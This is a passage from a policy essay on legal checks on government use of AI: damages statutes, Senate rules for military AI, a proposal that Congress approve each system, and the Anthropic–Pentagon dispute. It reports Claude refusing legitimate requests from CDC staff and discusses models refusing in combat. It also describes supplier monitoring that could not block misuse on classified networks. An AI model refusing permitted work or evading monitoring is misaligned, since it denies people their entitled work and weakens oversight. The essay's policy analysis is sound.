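The Privacy Act of 1974 provides at least $1,000 to people harmed by certain deliberate violations, but the Supreme Court has held that they must first prove actual damages. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), federal agencies had compared pilots' records with benefit records and learned that one pilot had HIV. The court held that he could not recover damages for mental distress under the Act, even if the agencies had broken the law. To avoid this result, a new statute would have to state that distress counts as actual damages, or set a payment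 that does not depend on proof of loss.

Fixed payments would be quicker too. Paying $1,000 to each of Robodebt's 433,000 victims would cost $433 million, not far below the compensation Australia agreed to pay after years of litigation. People with larger losses could still make individual claims. The statute should also not require proof that an official meant to break the law, because an automated system may decide a case without any official looking at it.

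Damages may not deter agencies much. Taxpayers bear the cost, often after the responsible minister has left office. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in 2000 that governments respond to votes more than to money, so paying compensation need not change what they do. Embarrassment and a lost court case ended Australia's Robodebt scheme before the government had paid any class action settlement, which partly supports his argument. Liability for every error could also push officials back to slower manual methods that produce just as many errors.

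The best case is for a narrower right that applies when an agency skips a duty, such as giving notice, testing the system or offering a hearing, and someone suffers as a result. The agency could avoid liability by carrying out these duties. The right should cover automated decisions in general, because a statute limited to AI as OMB defines it might exclude another scheme like Robodebt.

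## Statutory limits and approval by the legislature

A legislature can act before anyone uses an AI system, whereas courts usually act after one has harmed someone. The legislature can write rules for every system of a certain type, or require agencies to get its approval for each system. Congress has been working on such general rules for military AI since mid-2026. Requiring approval for each system is still mostly a proposal, although some American cities already do so for surveillance equipment.

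### The Senate's rules for military AI

The Senate Armed Services Committee writes the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. In June 2026 it added rules on military AI and autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has activated them. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's text has these main requirements:

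- Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".
- Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon's testing director must make sure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
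- The Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Nobody may use AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

The nuclear ban is the clearest of these rules, but it is narrow. A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. If AI had detected the missiles, judged the warning to be real and chosen targets for a counter-attack, the president would still make the decision, but would base it almost entirely on the software's output. A bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June would also have banned AI from targeting nuclear weapons, but the committee's text has no such ban.

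The rules on human judgment leave far more to the Pentagon. An officer who supervises 200 drones may have a button that stops an attack, but doesn't have time to think about each target as an officer who supervises one drone does. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a separate bill from which the committee adopted substantial parts, defines ultimate human responsibility as an ability to understand, supervise and stop a weapon, but doesn't require anyone to use that ability in any particular attack.

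Kelly's bill also requires a means of intervention only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could design a missile that cuts off radio contact after launch to avoid jamming, and then argue that a stop button is not appropriate for that design. Keeping this wording would make any final law much weaker.

The duty to keep records may be more useful. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that early in the war with Iran, a missile attack on a school near a military base killed 175 people, mostly young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that the Pentagon's Maven targeting software had relied on old information, since the site had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. An officer who carefully reviewed that information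 could have made the same mistake, so a rule on human judgment might not have helped. Records would not have prevented the attack either, but investigators could use them to find the outdated entry and look for others like it.

### The Pentagon's directive and the rival bills

Much of the committee's text is already Pentagon policy. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not clearly define them. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, although the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The committee would write the review process into law and add testing criteria, the incident repository and the nuclear ban.

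The main advantage of a statute is that the Pentagon cannot rewrite it. On 5 June, days before the committee finished its draft, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment of AI and to update the directive within 90 days. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's provision would effectively override that order by keeping humans involved in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. That is too optimistic, because although the Pentagon could not abolish human judgment required by statute, it could decide that very little is appropriate for a particular weapon.

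The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of this technology. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists a section on building an "ecosystem" for AI agents "at scale and speed" alongside the section on human oversight.

Kelly's bill would leave enforcement mostly to the Pentagon. It would bar the Pentagon from fielding a weapon that can attack without human supervision until the testing director certified it, and would require new tests after any significant software update. This is a real check before deployment, but the director works for the defence secretary, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds. The bill has no penalties for officials who ignore it. Congress would get a classified briefing on incidents twice a year.

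Congress has a modest way to punish non-compliance. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes how the Senate's defence bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. Legislators could also restrict the travel of officials who failed to set up the incident repository, without needing a prosecutor or a judge.

Democrats introduced several competing bills on military AI. The committee's text largely follows one by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, senior senators on defence, and includes substantial parts of the bill that Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Gillibrand, Elissa Slotkin and Adam Schiff had their own proposals. The Arms Control Association finds the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. It presumably means Gillibrand's, Slotkin's and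 Schiff's, because Kelly's Senate bill does not mention surveillance.

General wording is a bigger problem for surveillance than for weapons, because so much surveillance is already legal or legally disputed. A rule against unlawful surveillance would not clearly stop a military intelligence agency from buying Americans' location data and searching it with AI unless the rule explicitly covered purchased data.

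### The bill in December 2026

The AI rules are stuck because of disagreements that have little to do with AI. The committee approved the defence bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly himself voted no, objecting to the bill's $1.15 trillion cost and to Trump's defiance of Congress in going to war with Iran. On 14 July the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026), but the motion failed because it needed 60 votes.

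The House passed its own version of the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027 on 22 July. Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) and Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* give the vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives it as 219 to 206. The House also arranged to attach a contentious voter identification bill. Its version would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, so some kind of incident reporting has a good chance of surviving negotiations with the Senate.

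On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards passing the defence bill in one package with temporary government funding and other measures. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that he thought the defence bill had "come together", but negotiators had not yet released a final text, so it was unclear whether the Senate's AI rules would survive. Funding was due to run out on 11 December, which left legislators little time to read the final text.

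### Approval of particular systems

Even a strong version of the Senate's rules would apply only to the Pentagon, which leaves out the FBI, immigration officers and federal prosecutors. O'Keefe's proposal of May 2026 concentrates on those domestic powers. He argues that Congress cannot foresee every choice that goes into designing an AI system, and that a capable system may find loopholes in whatever rules Congress writes. Legislators would find it easier to judge one finished system than to write rules for all possible ones. O'Keefe would have Congress do so in these steps:

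1. Congress passes a statute listing "Protected Use Cases", in which abuse could threaten the constitutional order and remedies afterwards are weak. His candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
2. The statute prohibits AI in these uses by default.
3. The statute approves some low-risk classes in advance. One candidate is "narrow" AI, which does a limited task.
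4. Agencies may develop and test systems for protected uses without approval. Congress funds this generously, so that suppliers will take part even though it may reject the result.
5. During testing, the agency briefs the relevant committees and asks which tests they want to see.
6. The president submits a proposal that describes the system, its safeguards and its test results, and states who may use it and for what.
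7. Congress negotiates changes and approves the system through ordinary legislation. It may set an expiry date, require reports, and make the approval void if the agency breaks a condition.

The default prohibition would still apply to every other system, including O'Keefe's imagined system that searches the government's combined data for crimes. An agency could build and test that system, but could not use it to investigate anyone until Congress passed a law allowing it.

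Federal employees who wilfully broke the prohibition would face civil and criminal penalties, as would suppliers who wilfully helped them. O'Keefe compares this to the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not provided. But prosecutors have almost never used that act's criminal penalties, and a president could pardon officials who carried out his orders. The penalties might deter suppliers more, since a large company has many other customers and would not want to depend on a pardon.

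### The Posse Comitatus Act and Senate confirmation

O'Keefe's proposal is structured like the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which bars the regular armed forces from enforcing domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Congress banned a whole class of uses and kept the power to make exceptions, instead of trying to list every bad use of soldiers.

The act has influenced how military lawyers advise commanders, but it is hard to enforce against a determined president. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had violated the act by using troops in Los Angeles, by which time most of the troops had left. Another statute, the Insurrection Act, gives presidents a broad exception, so the strength of a default prohibition depends heavily on what Congress exempts.

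The other model is Senate confirmation. The Constitution requires the Senate to approve the heads of departments, but not the millions of people who work under them, because senators could never examine them all. O'Keefe argues that if one AI system did most of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of department head. Senators also judge nominees partly on their character, which no statute could define precisely. O'Keefe thinks legislators could similarly judge an AI system by how it behaved in tests.

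One weakness of this analogy is that a nominee usually changes little in the year after the hearing, while an agency may replace the model inside a system several times a year. O'Keefe would let Congress approve some changes in advance, such as security fixes, and forbid others, such as adapting the system for riskier uses. He does not say whether a new model would need a new vote. Requiring one would often leave agencies using outdated models, but without one, a system could come to behave completely differently from the one Congress approved.

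### Why one chamber cannot have a veto

Congress cannot give the House or the Senate alone the power to block an agency's deployment of AI. It put vetoes of this kind into many statutes in the twentieth century, until the Supreme Court ruled them out in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Immigration officials decided to let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, remain in the United States. The law allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such decisions, and in 1975 the House voted to overrule this one. The Supreme Court held that the House could not do this alone, because when Congress changes people's legal rights or duties, both chambers must pass the measure and send it to the president, who can veto it.

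O'Keefe's proposal avoids this problem because the prohibition comes from the initial statute, which both chambers have passed in the normal way. A chamber that later refuses to approve a system changes nobody's legal position, because the existing prohibition stays in force. The practical result is close to the one-chamber veto that the Court struck down, but it is lawful because the system was already prohibited.

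### Counting the votes

At present an agency can generally use AI unless a law forbids it. If the president defends the use, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Under a default prohibition, the president would be the one who needed a new law:

| | Today | Under a default prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that can stop the use | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 218 representatives, or 51 senators, or usually 41 senators |
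| Votes the president needs to use the system | 146 representatives or 34 senators, to uphold his veto | 218 representatives and usually 60 senators |

The figure of 41 senators comes from the Senate's own rules, which require 60 votes to end debate on most bills. The defence bill failed in July for this reason, even though more senators voted for it than against it. A majority of senators could change these rules, so this part of the protection is less secure than the rest.

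Trump's 2019 emergency declaration over the border wall shows how much it matters whether an emergency continues or ends by default. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, the House by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds, so the emergency continued. If it had needed Congress's approval to continue, either of the first two votes would have ended it.

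Government spending is already prohibited unless a law provides for it, which gives Congress leverage. In December, Democrats were using that leverage to demand limits on military operations against Iran. It works less well for AI, which agencies can often buy with small amounts from a general budget. The Small Business Administration's fraud pilot cost $300,000, and few legislators would risk a government shutdown to stop a purchase of that size.

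Congress would approve a system by passing a law, so a president who liked the system could veto a repeal, and opponents would again need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override the veto. O'Keefe suggests expiry dates for particularly risky systems, but the risk of a veto is a reason to put one in nearly every approval. If an approval lasted two years, the president would need each new Congress to approve the system again.

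Congress would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to enact the default prohibition.

### Gridlock and lack of expertise

Congress may be a poor choice to approve complex software when it cannot pass its own budget. By 30 November 2026, none of the 12 annual spending bills had become law, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. The House had passed three and the Senate none. O'Keefe accepts that gridlock is a reasonable concern but argues that automating the executive without closer oversight would be worse. He also points out that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of soldiers and their daily rations.

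Gridlock in Congress currently helps agencies that use AI, because they can carry on while Congress does nothing. Under a default prohibition, gridlock would instead help those who wanted to stop a system. That change is sensible for an AI prosecutor, because a year's delay would do little harm compared with the possible abuse. It is harder to defend for a tool that helps detectives search a seized computer for evidence of child abuse.

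Congress could guarantee a vote within, say, 90 days of receiving a proposal and limit the time for debate, as it has often done for trade agreements. This would prevent party leaders from blocking a proposal by never scheduling a vote. But limiting debate would also mean that 41 senators could no longer block approval, so a bare majority could approve a system.

Without such a procedure, approvals would probably end up in large packages like the one Thune was preparing in December. Legislators who opposed an AI system would then have to vote against soldiers' pay or government funding to stop it. That would make the check much weaker, even though approval would require the same number of votes.

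To deal with the lack of expertise, O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with technical staff, security clearances and secure computers on which members of Congress could try prototypes. Some staff would work for the majority party, some for the minority and some for both. He does not want Congress to depend on the executive's AI testers, whose superiors might want to deploy the systems being tested.

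This is a good answer as long as the office exists. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972, but a new majority stopped funding it in 1995. Another new majority could do the same to its successor. O'Keefe would protect the minority's share of the funding, but a later Congress could repeal that protection too.

### Vague definitions and lost capacity

The proposal depends on how the law defines protected uses, narrow AI and testing. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has already moved a working licence-plate tracking tool back to "pilot" status, which shows how an agency might exploit the definition of testing. O'Keefe calls defining testing "a manageable legislative drafting task". It would be easier if the statute barred agencies from using a test's results to investigate, arrest or charge a real person.

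Exempting narrow AI systems is a more serious problem. O'Keefe would exempt them because they are unlikely to replace enough civil servants to be destabilising, which is probably right. But facial recognition is narrow AI, and the best evidence that AI helps a government suppress protest comes from Chinese police forces' purchases of facial recognition. The exemption could also cover a model that rates benefit claimants or immigrants. An exemption based on what the system can do to people would work better than one based on how general its abilities are.

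The executive will also interpret whatever words Congress chooses. In negotiations over Iran, Democrats wanted to stop funding "offensive" operations. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, called the proposal "a fiction" because the administration has classified all its actions against Iran as defensive, according to Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope* (2026). Officials could similarly claim that an AI system that picks suspects is a filing tool. To prevent this, the statute could let a court or the GAO decide whether a use is protected.

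Overly broad definitions would damage ordinary government work. A detective who used a chatbot to translate a witness's statement would be using AI in a criminal investigation, and would be breaking the law unless Congress had approved translation in advance. O'Keefe would exempt many agencies from the scheme entirely, so the burden would fall mainly on police, prosecutors and domestic intelligence. These agencies could also most easily blame Congress for an unsolved crime.

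In 2019, San Francisco began requiring city departments to get approval from the elected board of supervisors before using surveillance technology. In March 2024, voters passed a measure that lets the police use a new technology for up to a year before they seek approval. Public worry about crime may therefore weaken an approval requirement, even in a city that was unusually willing to adopt one.

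O'Keefe's proposal has no exception for emergencies. Germany's rule for armed deployments abroad is a possible model. Parliament has to approve these deployments, but in an emergency the government can send troops first and ask afterwards. If parliament refuses, the government must bring them home. A similar rule for AI could allow 30 days of emergency use, after which the system would have to stop unless Congress had approved it. Without a fixed end, the emergency exception would soon become the normal way to deploy AI.

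### A loyal majority

A president whose party controls Congress might get approval for almost anything. The Senate, for example, rarely rejects nominees and last voted down a proposed cabinet member in 1989. But senators can also influence nominations without a vote. Matt Gaetz withdrew as Trump's choice for attorney general in November 2024 because he lacked support among Republican senators. An agency that expected a difficult hearing might likewise drop its most alarming plans before seeking approval.

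A default prohibition would also give the minority party in the Senate a say over AI that it does not have today, because approving an AI system would take 60 votes and a party rarely holds 60 seats. Republicans won 53 seats in 2024, so they would have needed at least seven other senators. The minority would keep this say only as long as the Senate keeps the 60-vote rule.

Legislative approval would be a weaker check in countries such as Britain or Canada, where the government normally controls a majority in the elected chamber. Germany's parliament has almost always approved military deployments, but its approvals limit the number of troops and usually expire after a year, so ministers regularly have to explain what the soldiers are doing. A parliament that had to approve AI systems could get some of the same benefit, even if it seldom refused one.

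A majority in Congress loyal to the president would not stop the president under present law either, so a default prohibition seems no worse in this respect. But approval might make it harder for someone harmed by an approved system to win a case, because American courts are more willing to uphold a president's actions when Congress has authorised them. An unconstitutional search would still be unlawful, but the person could no longer argue that the agency had acted without authority.

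Presidents will sometimes use systems that Congress approved for a predecessor. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so they could refuse to approve Trump's systems for the next two years. They might approve systems much more readily for a Democratic president, whose successor would then inherit them. Congress could guard against this by making every approval expire a few months after a new president takes office.

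## Limits set by suppliers and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that sells AI to a government can refuse certain uses even if no law forbids them. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes, and the Pentagon responded by trying to exclude the company from military supply chains. The lawsuits that followed are the best evidence so far of how well a supplier's refusal can limit a government's use of AI.

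### How a supplier can limit a government

A supplier has four main ways to limit what a government customer does:

- It can write a use policy and make the customer agree to it in the contract.
- It can train the model to refuse some requests.
- It can run software that watches for forbidden uses and blocks them.
- It can withdraw, by closing the customer's account or declining to supply the next model.

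Some of these controls work badly on a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes how they applied to Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies. Claude Gov's monitoring software gave requests a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. Anthropic also could not read the Pentagon's requests, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

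Anthropic therefore had to trust the government to follow the use policy. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to search millions of Americans' messages, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it. Anthropic could then have complained of a breach of contract or refused to supply the next model, but the installed copy would have kept working.

Withdrawing software has more effect when it runs on the supplier's own computers. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. But the newspaper also reported that the unit seemed to have moved the data elsewhere before Microsoft acted.

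Limits trained into a model apply even when nobody monitors its use, but they can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but the Pentagon later used the episode against the company in court.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

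American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but the terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic's restrictions with an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even if the supplier's use policy forbids it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put the clause into every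 contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two exclusions. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. His main concern about surveillance was that AI enables kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address.

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the government exclude it as a supplier for security reasons, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that the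 company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to the military.

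Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two statutes. The decision rested on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with the company, called Anthropic "hostile". In a 4 March email to Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

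OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The extracts it published allow all lawful uses, but state that its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses purchased data. Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had described "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

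OpenAI said that under its deal with the Pentagon it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software, which could give it more practical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. But the contract's wording on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's, because it bans only what law or policy already restricts. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it, but the company has published only extracts of the contract.

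According to press reports, xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February, before Anthropic's deadline. Google reportedly signed a similar agreement in April. Its contract reportedly states that the model should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. If these reports are right, the Pentagon decides for itself whether it is respecting Google's concerns.

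### The rulings for Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the statutes have different routes for appeal. Lin, in San Francisco, heard the challenges to the orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced on social media and to the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law on military purchases of sensitive computer systems.

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending the orders and the designation. The Pentagon could still change suppliers by lawful means. She wrote that if it was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors.

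Lin's final judgment of 27 August examined the evidence in much more detail. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that Congress had meant secret acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

The Pentagon's technical case had also failed. Michael's memo claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not, and the government did not dispute that evidence. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, and that many other technology suppliers could try the same thing.

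Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law required. He had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his six letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. Pentagon regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead, while he was also trying to win the negotiation.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its speech and giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Some of the best evidence came from Michael's own memo, in which he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin rejected only one of the company's main claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop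 using its products.

### The ruling for the Pentagon

The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) and went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military purchasing during a war.

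On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The result depended heavily on the wording of FASCSA, which covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that a company can "manipulate" its product without meaning harm. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, it was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply altered versions.

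The majority also thought it reasonable to fear that Claude would fail in combat. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The judges found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its public statements. They also held that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond, even though it could respond only after the designation.

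Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA required malicious intent, as Section 3252 does. The text gives her reading some support, since courts often interpret a general phrase such as "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, and sabotage is plainly hostile. But Congress left the word "adversary" out of this part of FASCSA, after using it in Section 3252. The majority's reading could still apply very broadly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would be a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

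The two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, but they did not directly contradict each other about what the statutes mean. Steptoe notes that the majority did not dispute Lin's reading of Section 3252 or her view that Anthropic had no bad motive. Lin's account of why the Pentagon acted fits the documents better, since the memo included complaints about the press and Michael was still pursuing a deal after the designation. The majority was right that the dispute began over a contract term, but that does not explain why Hegseth went so much further than ending the contract.

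The majority's evidence that Claude was unreliable was also fairly weak. The CDC had been using the commercial version, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation Michael complained about. Still, a military commander can replace a model before it fails in battle.

Together, the rulings let civilian agencies use Claude and let defence contractors use it for unrelated business, but they leave Anthropic excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain. In October, Steptoe reported that the Pentagon had not posted the formal order needed to apply this exclusion broadly.

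On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending later that month. Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California judgment.

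### Should a company be able to refuse?

The Pentagon has a good democratic argument, since voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but nobody elected Amodei. Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

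Another company might set much worse limits than Anthropic did, or make them up during a war. In 2023 Elon Musk said that he had refused a request to switch on his company's Starlink satellite internet near Sevastopol to help Ukraine attack the Russian fleet. Whether or not he was right to refuse, one businessman's decision could have changed the course of a battle.

Anthropic's exclusions were less arbitrary, because the Pentagon knew about them in advance and could plan around them. But Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A call would be useless if missiles were minutes away, and requiring one would give the company the kind of control during operations that makes Musk's decision troubling. A better contract would list exceptions in advance, such as shooting down incoming missiles.

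A model that refuses a request in combat can lead to deaths. For example, a ship's crew could die if the AI they use to identify incoming drones refuses to help because it mistakes the request for an order to kill people autonomously. This is a strong argument for testing military models thoroughly, but a weaker one against Anthropic's contract terms. The terms could not stop Claude from working in the middle of a battle, and removing them would not remove refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model.

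Claude's unpredictability also supports Anthropic's position on weapons. At the hearing in May, Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If Claude is so unpredictable that it might refuse an order, it probably shouldn't be trusted to choose whom to kill.

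Both sides accept that a company may decline to sell to the government. Thayer (2026), who supported the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, accepts this in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* but objects to a supplier taking the government's business while reserving control over lawful military uses. That objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to end a contract, but not to stop a caterer from using Claude for weddings. The government conceded in court that no statute allowed Hegseth to impose a ban that broad.

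Ending its own contract may not be enough for the Pentagon, because its contractors' products can also include Claude. In a television interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that Anthropic's terms ban using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. If so, a missile manufacturer could hardly use it. But according to Lin's judgment, Anthropic was insisting only on its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare by the time the talks broke down.

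The Pentagon's promise to obey the law gives little protection where the law has gaps. Suppose a military intelligence agency buys location data on millions of Americans and asks a model to list everyone who attended certain protests. Courts have not settled whether buying such data requires a warrant. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide whether the request was lawful, probably in secret, and the supplier could not object that the contract forbade it. The Pentagon could also loosen its own directive on autonomous weapons until Congress writes the directive's requirements into law.

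Supplier limits are useful mainly until legislators fill the gaps in the law. They are a poor permanent solution because a company can trade them away in a private negotiation, and voters may never find out. A legislature that objects to companies making these decisions can make them itself by passing laws.

### When another supplier says yes

Buying from several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one company's model fails or its owner tries to control military decisions. It also makes a secret loyalty in one company's model less dangerous, since that model would not run everything. But it makes a supplier's refusal a much weaker check on the government.

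An order that needs 100 officials to carry it out can fail if a few refuse, whereas a government usually needs only one willing supplier. Eight AI companies have agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks. If each independently had a 90% chance of refusing a particular use, the government would still have a 57% chance (1 − 0.9^8) of finding one that agreed. If each had a 50% chance of refusing, the government's chance would rise to 99.6%.

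When one supplier refuses, an agency can turn to another. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for the Pentagon's Project Maven after thousands of employees protested, and other companies, including Palantir, carried on the work. An agency could also do without a willing supplier by running an open-weight model.

A supplier's refusal can still be valuable if competitors' models are worse or take months to install. Freedom Bunker reports that Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, and that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after their talks collapsed. A refusal can also expose a plan that officials would rather discuss in private. The public learned what the Pentagon was asking for because Anthropic said no, and OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms when people criticised its deal with the Pentagon. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief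 supporting Anthropic, although their employers were selling to the Pentagon.

Punishing one supplier may make others less willing to refuse. Before Lin's injunction, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A start-up that sold mainly to the military probably could not survive such measures, but Anthropic could, and it raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

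Suppliers could make refusal more effective by all adopting the same limits, but competition law may prevent them from agreeing on terms. A statute could instead set the limits for all of them. Congress could also require the Pentagon to report whenever a supplier refuses a use on safety or civil liberties grounds, and to say whether another company accepted it. The Pentagon could still switch suppliers, but Congress would know what the first one had refused.

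## AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

Refusals that a supplier trains into a model keep working on a classified network, but nobody elected the supplier to decide what a government may do. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by taking the limits from the law. It argues that AI agents with government power should obey a broad set of laws even when officials order them not to.

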